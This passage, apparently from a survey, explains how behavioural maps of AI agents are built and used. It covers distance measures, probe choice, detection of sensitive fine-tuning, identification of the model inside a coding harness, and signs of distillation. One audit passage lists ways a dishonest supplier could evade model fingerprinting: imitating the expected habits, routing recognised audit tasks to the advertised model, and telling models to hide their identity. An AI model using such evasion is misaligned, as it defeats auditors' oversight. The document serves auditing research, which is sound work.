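Comparing distributions also takes many more answers. Suppose we treat the coin-tossing agent as two agents and collect ten answers from each. By chance, one will say 10 more often than the other, and with σ = 5 the standard estimate of the distance between them is typically about 0.29. That is half the true distance between the coin-tosser and the agent that always says 5. With 100 answers each, the error falls to about 0.09. For 100 agents and 100 questions, collecting 50 answers per question from each agent instead of one raises the total from 10,000 answers to 500,000.

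Zhang and colleagues could rarely collect several samples from the same state, so they pooled each policy's pairs of states and next states and compared the pools. Pooling requires fewer samples, but two policies can appear to differ because they visited different states, even if they would have the same effect in any given state. Fixed questions avoid this problem because every agent can answer the same question as often as the budget allows.

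More repeats do not help if the text embeddings miss the difference between two responses. "Issue the refund now" and "Do not issue the refund now" share most of their words, so an embedding model may give them similar vectors. "Send the customer's money back" means nearly the same as the first sentence but could be further from it than the second is. Two agents that always issue refunds but write in different styles could then be further apart on the map than an agent that always issues refunds and one that always refuses. Embedding models differ in how well they separate such sentences, so it is worth testing a few pairs before drawing a map.

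For a refund agent, the obvious solution is to sort the answers into "pays", "refuses" and "asks for more information", and compare how often each agent gives each kind of answer. This is a *task-specific distance*. It handles both the coin-tosser and the opposite instructions. However, someone has to choose the categories and sort the answers correctly, and the map no longer reflects anything else, such as whether a refusal is polite or insulting.

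Li and colleagues built a task-specific distance into a learned map of policies. They trained a network to reproduce each policy's actions and to place policies with similar returns closer together than policies with different returns. They then searched the map for policies that would make a simulated robot achieve a given return for running forward without exceeding an energy limit. By the network's predictions, the search succeeded in 98 of 100 trials, compared with 11 of 100 for a network trained only to reproduce actions. When the researchers ran the resulting policies, the returns missed the target by about 12% with the first network and 41% with the second.

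Learning such a map requires the returns of every training policy, and its ordering holds only partly for new policies. A simple formula that predicted returns from the coordinates had a mean squared error of 0.03 on the training policies and 0.20 on new ones. The error on new policies was still much lower than the 0.85 for the map that only reproduced actions.

Zhang and colleagues tested their three distances by using a policy's coordinates to help a learning program estimate future reward. Coordinates based on the value distance led to the highest returns in all six control tasks, as expected when the purpose is to estimate value. For a simulated running robot, the average return was 3,935 with the value distance, 3,750 with the effect distance and 3,341 with the action distance. The advantage was often small in the other tasks. For a two-legged walker, the averages were 2,213, 2,180 and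 2,160 in the same order, and these differences are far smaller than the variation between runs.

### Why comparing everything doesn't work

Comparing agents on every feature they have doesn't avoid these choices. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved the *ugly duckling theorem*, which implies that if every possible feature counts equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

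Suppose agent A answers yes to both of two probes, B answers yes and then no, and C answers no to both. We can also describe them by whether they gave the same answer twice:

| Feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes to probe 1** | true | true | false |
| **Yes to probe 2** | true | false | false |
| **Same answer to both** | true | false | true |

On the two probes alone, A and B agree once, B and C agree once, and A and C never agree, so B lies between A and C. With the added feature, every pair agrees once, so the three agents are equally far apart.

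That feature might look like a trick, so we can include every feature that depends only on the two answers. There are four possible patterns of answers, and a feature is either true or false for each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 features. Any two agents with different patterns agree on exactly eight of them, because half of the features have the same truth value for both patterns. The same holds for any number of probes. Two agents that differ on one probe out of a thousand agree on half of all possible features, as do two agents that differ on all thousand.

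In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), the philosopher Nelson Goodman makes the same point by counting groups. If only three things exist, any two of them belong together to exactly two groups, the pair and the whole trio. With n things, any two share 2^(n−2) groups. We therefore can't work out which things are more alike by counting the properties they share, and have to decide which properties are important.

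Goodman objects that the importance of a property keeps changing. At an airport, a spectator may sort luggage by shape and colour, while the pilot cares more about weight and a passenger about owner and destination. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The colourless two look more alike, but one holds water, the other holds hydrochloric acid, and the red one holds water with a drop of vegetable dye. A thirsty person who knew this would group the red one with the water.

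Goodman also shows that things can be alike in pairs without having anything in common as a group. For example, one disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour is on all three. Likewise, each pair of agents in the table agrees on one feature, but all three agree on none. A tight cluster on a map may therefore have no trait that all its members share.

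Once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" seems redundant. If we know that two agents both pay refunds too early, calling them similar in that respect adds no information. This is the most awkward part of the argument for people who make behavioural maps.

These arguments rule out only a similarity that is independent of any point of view. Watanabe's count gives "said yes to probe 1 or no to probe 2, but not both" the same weight as "deleted the customer's records", but we are free to weight them differently. A similarity that changes with context can still be precise once the context is fixed, just as speed can be measured once a frame of reference is chosen.

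People's similarity judgements are harder to pin down than speeds because, as *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) argues, people may settle on the relevant features only while making the comparison. A map of agents avoids this problem by applying the same formula to every pair. When the formula covers hundreds of probes, the distance summarises a list of agreements and disagreements too long to read, so it isn't redundant in the way Goodman suggests.

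Goodman similarly concedes that when psychologists ask people to compare colours or tones in several ways, and the resulting maps closely agree, nearness on those maps is a reasonable standard measure of similarity between sensations under laboratory conditions. But he thinks the experiments create this measure rather than discover one that already existed. A behavioural map would have a similar status if different probes and formulas arranged the agents in much the same way.

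A philosophical paper on the *trouble with overall similarity* argues that similarities in different respects cannot be added up or weighed against differences, and it rejects the idea of a space in which similar things lie close together. This is a problem for a distance that combines tone, accuracy and speed, because there is no natural way to decide how much rudeness equals one wrong answer. Giving every question equal weight also assumes such a trade-off, which nobody has justified.

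Some sums do have a meaning of their own, though. Log-probabilities add up over the steps of a task because probabilities multiply, so a trajectory KL of 3 bits means 3 extra bits of message length, whatever mixture of choices produced it. Nobody has to decide how much each choice counts. But bits may not measure what people care about. If one agent begins its messages with "Hello" and another with "Hi", that difference can add more bits than an occasional wrongful refund.

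### Choosing a distance for a purpose

Suppose a company suspects that its supplier has quietly replaced the model behind its refund agent. Any change in behaviour is evidence, even one that doesn't affect customers, so the company should use the most sensitive action distance it can. If it wants a backup agent, it should compare effects, because it matters who gets a refund, not which commands the agent used. If it only wants the same share of cases resolved at the same cost, it can compare value. The same two agents may be far apart by the first measure and close together by the last.

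Once the company has fixed the probes, the way of measuring responses and the purpose, the distance between two agents is a claim that someone else can check. Across 200 recorded requests, the agents' probabilities of paying, refusing and asking might differ by an average of 0.08. That doesn't mean they are similar in general. The company also has to test whether the distance is useful for its purpose, by checking whether agents that are close on the map can replace each other. Fujikawa and colleagues' ALFWorld map, for example, was a better guide than model family to which models act alike, but not to which ones solve the same tasks.

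## How the choice of probes shapes the map

A behavioural map can show only the differences that its probes bring out. Changing the probes can therefore change which agents are neighbours, even if the agents and the distance formula stay the same.

Suppose a shop is comparing four customer-service agents, W, X, Y and Z. Some of its probes are about money, such as whether to refund a customer who has lost the receipt. Others are about privacy, such as whether to give a caller the delivery address of someone the caller claims is a relative. Each agent answers every probe on a topic in the same way:

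| | Money probes | Privacy probes |
|---|---|---|
| **W** | yes | no |
| **X** | yes | yes |
| **Y** | no | no |
| **Z** | no | yes |

A map made from the money probes puts W and X at one point and Y and Z at another, 1.0 away. A map made from the privacy probes puts W with Y and X with Z. A map made from equal numbers of both probes puts the agents at the corners of a square with sides of 0.71, so every agent has two equally close neighbours. All three maps are accurate, but a shop losing money to fraud needs a different map from a shop leaking addresses.

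### Detecting sensitive training data

Helm and colleagues measured how much the choice of questions matters for detecting whether a model was trained on a sensitive topic. They used Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions and answers on ten topics, and treated "Politics & Government" as sensitive and six other topics, including health and sports, as not sensitive. They left the remaining three topics out of training.

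They then fine-tuned a version of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat 50 times, each time on 500 question-answer pairs. Each run produced an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. They trained half the adapters only on non-sensitive topics and the other half on mixtures that included varying amounts of politics.

The researchers made DKPS maps of the 50 adapters from one answer per question. With ten random questions about politics, the two groups separated, and adapters that had seen more politics were generally further from the boundary. With ten questions from the three unused topics, the groups were hard to tell apart.

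They measured this with Fisher's linear discriminant, which finds the direction across the map that best separates two labelled groups and classifies other agents by their position along it. Ten politics questions gave about the same error rate as 50 unrelated ones.

Position along that direction also reflected how much politics an adapter had seen, but only with the politics questions. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.42 for the politics questions (about 71% of pairs in the right order) and 0.08 for the unrelated questions, which is no better than chance. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because, judging by the reported p-values, the comparison seems to have included only the 25 exposed adapters. With so few, chance alone typically shifts the correlation by about 0.14.

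Helm, Ohata and Priebe found firmer support in a larger follow-up, in which they trained 100 adapters for a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and averaged the results over 500 random trials. Politics questions gave the lowest error at every list length, unrelated questions gave the highest, and a mixture fell in between.

The same pattern held for agents that differed in other ways. In one test, half of 100 versions of Mistral Small had an extra sentence in their instructions telling them to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. Requests for recommendations identified these versions better than factual questions did. In another test, 120 versions of Ministral 8B could look things up in a fictional company's documents, and some could also open restricted finance or personnel files. Questions about finance and personnel identified those versions better than general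 questions about the company did.

### Why unrelated questions still help

Even the unrelated questions did better than chance in all three tests. Helm and colleagues had seen the same result in their original experiment when they used enough questions, and they suggest two reasons. People use different words for politics than for other topics, so training on politics can change how a model writes about anything. The topics also overlap, since a question about sports, for example, may touch on betting laws.

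An investigator can sometimes detect a difference between two agents without knowing which topic caused it, but the distance between them on the map doesn't identify the cause. For example, two adapters may be far apart on questions about music because one of them was trained on text about politics.

Helm, Ohata and Priebe write the squared difference between agents i and j on question q as a sum,

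d²(i, j; q) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ(q) φ_ℓ(i, j).

Each ℓ is one way in which the agents can differ, φ_ℓ(i, j) is how much agents i and j differ in that way, and α_ℓ(q) is how strongly question q brings out that difference. The shop's agents can differ in two ways, on money and on privacy, and a money probe has an α of 1 for money and 0 for privacy.

If a share ρ of the available questions has an α of 0 for some difference, then m random questions all miss it with probability ρ^m. When ρ is 95%, ten random questions all miss the difference 60% of the time, 50 miss it 8% of the time, and 90 miss it 1% of the time. A targeted list needs fewer questions, but a broad list is safer when the mapmaker doesn't know what to look for.

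Broad lists of questions also dilute differences between agents. If two agents disagree completely on five questions out of 100 and agree on the rest, the distance between them is only 0.22, and random variation in the other 95 answers may hide it. Real questions are also rarely either fully relevant or irrelevant. Most of those in the three tests had an α above zero, so the formula underestimates how well lists of weakly related questions work.

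### Questions, texts, states or recordings

Questions work with any agent that returns text, but they only test what an agent says. A refund agent may say that it always checks the receipt and then pay without checking. Recorded trajectories test which action an agent chooses, but only in the situations they contain, a limit that Fujikawa and colleagues note for their own maps. Their household recordings also predicted success on web pages poorly. For a policy that plays a game or controls a robot, the natural probe is a state, because the policy's only response is an action.

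When the probes are fixed texts, their source can change which models sit close together. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira made a second kind of map by measuring how much the prompt raises the log-probability of a response, compared with the same response without the prompt. Models that had trained on the collection the probes came from tended to sit close together, and the same models were more scattered when the probes came from a different collection. The researchers saw this by looking at plots of a few models, and they say the pattern is not consistent.

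Two models with similar overall scores can still differ on particular kinds of text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compared Llama and OLMo models of the same size, whose perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text overall) differed by less than 0.1, yet it found more distinct contexts that separated these models than in any of its other comparisons. OLMo was better at predicting semicolons, some kinds of spacing and the HTML in reference lists. A map made from novels might therefore place the two models closer together than a map made from web pages would.

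### More questions or more repeats

A mapmaker who can afford 1,000 answers per agent could ask 1,000 questions once or 100 questions ten times. The error bound from Acharyya and colleagues for the table behind the map has two parts. Leaving out constants, they are

n/√(mr) + 1/r,

for n agents, m questions and r answers to each question. The first part depends on the total number of answers, so it is the same for both plans. The second depends only on the number of repeats, and asking more questions doesn't reduce it.

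The second part arises because random variation makes agents look further apart than they are. Suppose two identical agents each have a 50% chance of saying yes to any probe. If each answers every probe once, they disagree on about half the probes and appear 0.71 apart, whether there are ten probes or 10,000. An agent that always says yes also appears 0.71 away from each of them, so the map shows the identical agents as no closer to each other than to that agent. With ten answers per probe, the distances are about 0.22 and 0.52, much closer to the true values of 0 and 0.5.

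If all the agents are equally erratic, their variation adds the same amount to every squared distance and doesn't change which agents are nearest to each other. But if some agents are more erratic than others, they look unlike every other agent, including each other.

Two answers per question are enough to remove this error on average. For each question, we multiply the difference between the two agents' first answers by the difference between their second answers. The random parts of the first and second answers are independent, so they cancel when we average over many questions, leaving the true squared distance, which is zero for the identical twins. With few questions the result can be slightly negative, which means the agents are too similar to tell apart.

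Adding questions can help because the list is usually a sample of the situations the mapmaker cares about. However often the same ten questions are repeated, the map covers only those ten. Helm, Johnson and Priebe used DKPS maps to predict models' benchmark scores from a few of the benchmark's questions. With fewer than ten questions, some random lists gave much better predictions than simply scoring the answers, while others gave no improvement or did worse. Results varied less with longer lists. For a set of legal tasks, the average error fell from 9.0 percentage points with one question to 3.4 with 64.

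Using more questions also made the choice of text embedding less important. On a set of mathematics problems, the best of six embedding models had about 20% less error than the worst with one question. With 30 or more, all six did about equally well.

After two answers per question, it is usually better to use the rest of the budget on new questions. Another repeat reduces only the randomness in one question's answers, while a new question also makes the map depend less on which questions happened to be chosen. The exception is when only the questions on the list matter, such as ten checks that a regulator requires. Setting the temperature to zero makes most repeats unnecessary, but if customers will use the agent at a higher temperature, the map won't describe the behaviour they get.

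### Near-duplicate probes

Suppose the shop starts with one money question and one privacy question, so its four agents form a square. Someone then adds nine rewordings of the money question. W and X, which differ only on privacy, now disagree on one of the 11 probes, so the distance between them falls from 0.71 to 0.30. W and Y, which differ only on money, move from 0.71 to 0.95 apart. The square has become a rectangle about three times as long as it is wide, although no agent has changed. An automatic rule for choosing dimensions might discard the short side, which would put W and X at the same point.

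Ten versions of a question have the same effect as one question with ten times the weight. If question q has weight w_q, the squared distance is

D²(i, j) = Σ_q w_q d²(i, j; q) / Σ_q w_q.

Giving each version of the money question a weight of 1/10 restores the square. The rewordings are still useful because their average depends less on the quirks of any one phrasing.

Deciding which probes are duplicates is harder. Similar wording is an unreliable guide, since adding "not" can reverse a question. Another approach is to treat two questions as redundant if their answers separate the same pairs of agents. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods of this kind. They group questions on which existing models show similar patterns of success, and keep one question from each group, called an *anchor point*. One version then weights each anchor point by the size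 of its group.

This reduces the amount of testing but preserves any imbalance in the original list. The shop would keep one money question with a weight of ten. Giving every group the same weight would correct this, but a group of questions about greetings would then count as much as a group about refunds, so someone still has to judge what matters. Questions that are redundant for the current agents may also distinguish future ones. All four of the shop's agents treat lost receipts and late returns alike, but a fifth might refund one and not the other.

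In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with more than 410,000 generated requests and looked for a subset that were as far apart as possible in meaning, weighting the distances by how much models disagreed on each request. This tended to remove near-copies and, when two requests were similar, to keep the one that models disagreed on more.

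### Choosing probes that separate agents

Randomly selected probes represent the pool they came from, but many of them may get the same answer from every agent. DISCO instead keeps the questions on which a set of existing models disagree most, and justifies this choice with an argument from information theory.

Suppose we pick an agent at random, see its answer to one probe and try to work out which agent we picked. The information in the answer is

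H(average of the agents' distributions) − average of H(each agent's distribution).

Here H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. If two agents both say yes half the time, their average distribution and each agent's own distribution all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the answer carries no information about which agent gave it. If one always says yes and the other always says no, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit but each agent's own is 0, so the answer identifies the agent. The formula therefore measures how much the agents' answers differ, excluding the uncertainty they share. If no two agents have the same overall score, the answer gives as much information about the agent's score as about its identity.

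Rubinstein and colleagues predicted a model's test score by feeding its full outputs on selected questions into a simple predictor, instead of just counting correct answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, this cut the computation needed for evaluation by 99.3%, and the predicted scores were off by 1.07 percentage points.

The proof covers one probe at a time, so it doesn't account for duplicates. For the shop's four agents, each of the ten money questions gives 1 bit of information, but all ten together still give only 1 bit. One money question and one privacy question together give 2 bits, enough to identify any of the four. Anyone who ranks probes by disagreement should also remove redundant ones.

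Helm, Ohata and Priebe choose questions by looking for a shared pattern of disagreement. They make a table with a row for each question and a column for each pair of agents, and fill it with the squared differences between the agents' answers. They use the table's strongest pattern to score each question by how much it contributes to the main difference among the agents, then separate the questions with scores near zero from the rest. This doesn't require knowing what the questions are about or which agents belong to which class.

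In all three tests, classification of agents was at least as accurate with high-scoring questions as with random ones, and at least as accurate with random questions as with low-scoring ones. With the company documents, ten high-scoring questions brought the error close to zero, while about 20 low-scoring ones left it above 10%. The questions selected by score only loosely matched those the researchers had designed to be relevant. Agreement was between 0.15 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, and the designed questions worked better than the selected ones.

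These tests also suit the method because the researchers built each collection of agents around one main difference. In a mixed collection, the agents might differ most in how long their answers are. The method would then select questions that bring out length, and a less prominent difference, such as a bias in medical advice, could disappear from the map.

When a map's purpose is known, the mapmaker can choose probes for that purpose. Helm, Johnson and Priebe drew many random lists of eight mathematics questions and used each list to map models whose scores were already known. They kept the list whose map best matched those scores. This list predicted the scores of nearly all the other models better than the average random list did. The benefit was smaller with longer lists.

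*Adaptive testing* chooses each agent's next question based on its answers so far, as some computerised exams do. A 2025 method by Hofmann and colleagues, cited by Rubinstein and colleagues, does this for language models. It relies on item response theory, which estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Adaptive testing needs fewer questions, but two agents may answer different ones, so a mapmaker can't compare their answers directly. The distance between the agents depends on the statistical model that links the questions. Adaptive testing therefore seems better suited to placing a new agent on an existing map than to making the map.

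Reinforcement learning researchers had earlier used training to choose the probes. In 2020, Harb and colleagues trained a network to predict a policy's return from its actions in a small set of artificial states, and adjusted those states during training to improve the predictions. In 2022, Faccio and colleagues found that a handful of these "crucial states" could be enough to reproduce a good policy for simple simulated robots. States can be adjusted this way because small changes to them have measurable effects on a policy's actions. Text is harder to adjust because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

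For language models, researchers can instead use prompts that force a choice. Zhang and colleagues started with a list of more than 3,000 values and asked models to write requests that set two of them against each other. One request asks for a short paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Some of these requests were too neutral to push models towards either value, so the researchers added variants in which the user already favours one.

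Twelve models answered about 300,000 varied requests, and another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. More than 220,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

### Does choosing for disagreement exaggerate differences?

If two agents give the same answer to 95 questions out of 100 and opposite answers to the other five, they are 0.22 apart on a map made from all 100. On a map made only from those five, they are 1.0 apart, the greatest possible distance, and appear to have nothing in common.

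Zhang and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, using three models as judges, including one of the five. All five passed on 76% of randomly chosen requests, but on only 18% of requests on which they disagreed strongly. Some of this drop is automatic, because very different answers are less likely to all be acceptable. Even the random requests were designed to create conflicts, so neither figure describes everyday use.

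A map made to find differences doesn't need to show how common they are, as long as nobody reads its distances as typical. An investigator looking for a hidden bias, for example, wants the questions that reveal it. But selecting questions this way can also change the order of the distances, as it does for the shop's four agents, so it isn't enough to say that the scale is arbitrary.

A better reply is that weights can undo the exaggeration. The method of Oyama, Kishino and colleagues favours texts on which models' scores vary most, but gives a text less weight the more likely it was to be picked. If the squared difference between two models is 9 on each of two texts and 1 on each of eight others, the average over all ten is 2.6, while a map made from only the two most divisive texts gives 9.

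If we instead pick texts in proportion to their squared differences, each divisive text has a probability of 9/26 and each of the others 1/26. Dividing the squared difference on the chosen text by ten times its probability then gives 2.6, whichever text we pick. With many models, no single set of probabilities works this perfectly for every pair, but dividing by the probability still corrects for the oversampling on average.

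Choosing texts this way reduces the number needed by a larger fraction when the sample is small. About 195 chosen texts gave distance estimates as accurate as those from 500 random texts, while about 4,200 were needed to match 7,500 random ones.

The correction works only if every text that matters had some chance of being picked. DISCO keeps the top-ranked questions and drops the rest, so no weighting of the selected questions can recover the average difference. It can still predict benchmark scores because its predictor is trained on results from models evaluated on the whole test, but that doesn't restore the distances between agents.

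Choosing probes by disagreement can also select for chance differences. If the identical twins that say yes half the time each answer 100 questions once, they will disagree on about 50. If we keep those 50 questions and reuse the same answers, the twins appear 1.0 apart. If we ask the 50 questions again, the distance falls to 0.71, the same as for any other questions. The method that uses two new answers per question reduces it to about zero. A mapmaker should therefore choose the probes with one set of answers and measure the distances with another.

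Even with correct weights and new answers, the result is an average over the pool of candidate probes. If the shop draws that pool from last year's customer requests, the map shows how differently its agents would have treated those customers.

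## What position and movement on the map reveal

People make behavioural maps mainly to learn things about agents that they haven't measured directly. An agent's neighbours might suggest how toxic its language is or which model its developers imitated, and a change in its position might show that a supplier has altered it. But agents can be close together for several reasons, and distance alone doesn't show which one applies.

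### Predicting toxicity and bias

Researchers normally measure how toxic a model's language is by collecting thousands of responses and having a second model score them. Helm and colleagues tested whether they could instead copy the score of the nearest model on a DKPS map, which places models by their answers to the same questions. They used 58 models, including base models, fine-tuned versions and *merges*, which combine the weights of several models.

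They gave every model prompts from a collection for testing toxicity, had a hate-speech classifier score the responses, and took the average as the model's toxicity. They measured bias similarly, with other prompts and another classifier. They then hid one model's score at a time and predicted it in three ways:

- the average score of all the other models
- the average score of the model's immediate relatives, meaning models it was fine-tuned or merged from and models made from it
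- the score of the nearest model on the map.

With enough prompts, the nearest model on the map gave the best predictions, so the map added information beyond knowledge of the family. This makes sense because a family graph does not distinguish a version that learned to write recipes from one that learned to insult people, while a map can separate them by their answers.

However, the prompts that produced each map came from the same collection as the prompts that produced the scores, so the toxicity result doesn't show that a map made from ordinary customer requests would predict toxicity. Running the toxicity classifier on the new model's few answers and taking the average is an obvious alternative that requires no map and no other models, but Helm and colleagues did not compare the map with it. In the benchmark tests by Helm, Johnson and Priebe, a map did not always beat direct scoring.

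Placing a model on the map with 20 prompts takes roughly a hundredth of the time needed to score it on 2,000, because most of the time goes into generating responses. This doesn't count the time needed to score the other models first. But predictions from very few prompts are less accurate.

Neighbours can also help predict the outcome of a single run. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, predicted whether a coding agent had succeeded from the outcome of the most similar run. Matching runs by the structure of their actions gave an F1 score of 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false positives and missed cases. This was better than choosing a run at random, which gave between 0.13 and 0.24, but still too low to rely on. Matching runs by the agents' written plans gave 0.16, no better than chance.

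### Recognising an agent by its habits

Coding agents have habits that can identify them. Oderinwale studied ten agents on SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, and reduced each run to actions such as searching the code, reading a file, editing and running a test. An algorithm then merged actions that often occurred together into longer procedures. A classifier used these procedures to attribute 85.7% of unseen runs to the right agent. The paper gives the chance level as 11.1%, which corresponds to nine equally likely agents rather than ten.

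The classifier did almost as well on tasks it hadn't been trained on, so it wasn't just memorising how each agent had solved a particular problem. But some agents were easy to recognise because of their harness. The Agentless harness follows a fixed procedure and took 13 steps every time. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which shared a harness, were much harder to identify, with F1 scores of 0.20 to 0.30.

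A customer may want to identify the model inside a known harness, because a company could advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed three pairs of small coding tasks for this purpose. The tasks show whether an agent checks its own work, how it recovers from a temporary test failure, and what it does when a test contradicts the user's instructions. Each pair has a normal version and a version with one change, such as a test command that fails the first time.

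One pass through all six tasks gives an agent 272 coordinates, including how often it edits files, whether it tests after its last edit, and how much its behaviour varies between tasks. Wang and colleagues ran each known model through the tasks 15 times in each harness to learn where its runs usually fall.

To compare a new run with these references, they used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies between runs of the same model. If x is the new run, m is a reference point and Σ is the table of variances and covariances, the squared distance is

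d² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m).

Suppose the number of tests an agent runs typically varies by 2, and the share of its edits it checks typically varies by 0.1. If these features vary independently, a difference of 2 tests counts as 1 unit, and a difference of 0.3 in the share counts as 3 units. The formula also avoids double-counting differences when features tend to rise and fall together.

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. In the first test, the system had to identify which of the 24 had produced each new run. In a harder test, they kept references for only 16 models, included runs from four models the system had never seen, and allowed it to answer "unknown".

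| | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct when all 24 models are known** | 91.4% | 98.9% | 96.3% |
| **Best earlier method on the same test** | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| **Known models correctly identified in the harder test** | 75.8% | 70.8% | 73.0% |
| **Unknown models mistaken for known ones** | 15.0% | 11.7% | 12.3% |

The lower two rows are more relevant to an audit, because a dishonest supplier could use a model that isn't in the reference collection. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 services that use OpenCode, ten of which have secretly swapped their model. At the rate in the table, the test would fail to confirm about 240 of the 990 honest services, so an auditor should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

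A match is evidence that two services behave similarly, but it doesn't prove that they use the same weights. A supplier might train a weaker model to imitate the expected habits, or recognise the audit tasks and send only those to the advertised model. Wang and colleagues didn't test either trick. They did try telling models to hide their identity and rewriting the models' final messages, which had little effect on accuracy. Each reference also applies to only one harness, so the auditor has to know which one the agent uses.

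### Looking for signs of distillation

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and can pass on habits as well as skills. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for inherited habits by comparing 18 models from eight providers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in thinking mode. The models handled customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company.

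Two agents that cancel a flight will both call the cancellation tool, so that shared call doesn't show how they are related. Only some agents look up the reservation again before cancelling. Yang and colleagues called a tool mandatory for a task if every successful model used it, and optional if only some did. They measured how often two models made the same choice about an optional tool. Counting mandatory tools too would have raised agreement between Claude and other companies' models by an average of 12.2 percentage points.

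The overall measure of tool-use similarity averages this agreement with two other scores. One compares habits such as reading a record before changing it or retrying a tool after an error, and the other compares how agents pass the result of one tool to the next. Separately, a language model rates the similarity of the agents' wording and reasoning from 1 to 5.

| Model compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Tool-use similarity | Wording and reasoning |
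|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5 (no thinking)** | 84.3% | 3.87 |
| **Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking)** | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| **Kimi-K2 (thinking)** | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 78.5% | 2.60 |
| **GPT-5** | 76.1% | 2.70 |
| **DeepSeek V3.1 (no thinking)** | 75.1% | 3.40 |

The two measures can disagree. Compared with DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3 Pro is more like Claude in how it uses tools but less like Claude in how it talks. Across the 16 models from other companies, the correlation between the measures was 0.49, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the measures capture largely independent kinds of behaviour. But with only 16 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8.

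Kimi-K2 stands out because it scores almost as high as Anthropic's own models despite coming from a different company, Moonshot. Yang and colleagues emphasise that it agreed with Claude on 82.6% of optional tool choices, compared with 81.0% for Claude Opus 4.1. A gap this small means little, because changing Kimi's temperature in a separate test moved its figure between 83.5% and 88.0%.

Kimi's 94.7% for passing results between tools is also less striking than it sounds, because the score ignores the overall size of the numbers it compares. It uses cosine similarity to compare the proportions between three numbers: the share of calls that use an earlier result, the length of the longest chain of such calls, and the share of reused results that go to two or more later calls. Suppose two agents each make six calls. One uses an earlier result only once, giving (0.2, 1, 0), and the other links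 five calls in a chain, giving (0.8, 4, 0). The second list is exactly four times the first, so their similarity is 100%, although the agents worked quite differently.

Yang and colleagues also compared eight models with both Claude and GPT-5. Kimi-K2 was 5.8 points closer to Claude than to GPT-5, which they interpret as a sign of inheritance. But all eight models were closer to Claude, and the gap for DeepSeek R1 was 7.7 points. If the gap were good evidence of distillation, the evidence would be stronger for DeepSeek R1 than for Kimi-K2.

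The best evidence comes from an experiment with a known answer. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on 200 of Claude's trajectories, then measured its similarity to Claude and to DeepSeek R1, which had played no part in the training. For comparison, they also used a standard measure that counts the edits needed to turn one graph of tool calls into another.

| | Similarity to Claude | Similarity to DeepSeek R1 |
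|---|---|---|
| **Tool use** | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| **Wording and reasoning (1 to 5)** | 2.03 → 3.39 | 2.00 → 2.81 |
| **Graph edits** | 0.42 → 0.65 | 0.39 → 0.59 |

By the tool-use measure, the student moved towards its teacher and away from the other model. The other two measures rose for both models, perhaps because the student had simply become better at the job. This supports the tool-use measure, but the evidence comes from only one student and one teacher.

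The experiment also shows why a single score can't identify a student. After training on Claude's work, the small model had a tool-use similarity of only 72%, lower than 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison. The tasks weren't identical, but a weak student can evidently resemble its teacher less than a strong model with no known connection to that teacher. The useful sign was the direction the student moved, but measuring that requires a copy of the model from before its training, which outsiders usually don't have.

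Oderinwale found a similar resemblance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student model trained on Claude's trajectories. Both were unusually likely to run a test immediately after creating a file. Oderinwale compared all their procedures using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the formula behind DISCO's choice of questions. It ranges from 0 for identical habits to 1 bit for habits with nothing in common.

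The student was closer to its teacher, a model from another developer, than different generations of one company's model family were to each other. The divergence was 0.25 between teacher and student and 0.52 between generations. It was 0.53 for Claude 3.5 in two different harnesses, but this is an extreme case because one harness, Agentless, follows a fixed procedure.

### Families and convergence

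Maps of many models can show whether model families stay distinct or become more alike. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 10,000 prompts to 32 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts came from 13 public tests of subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge and programming. For each pair of models, they measured the distance between the text embeddings of the two responses to each prompt, then averaged the distances across all prompts.

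For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same family. If neighbours were random, this would happen for about five. Three other embedding models gave 19 to 22, so the pattern doesn't depend on one choice of embedding. The count fell to 14 when the researchers ignored which prompt each response belonged to and compared only how a model's responses were arranged relative to one another.

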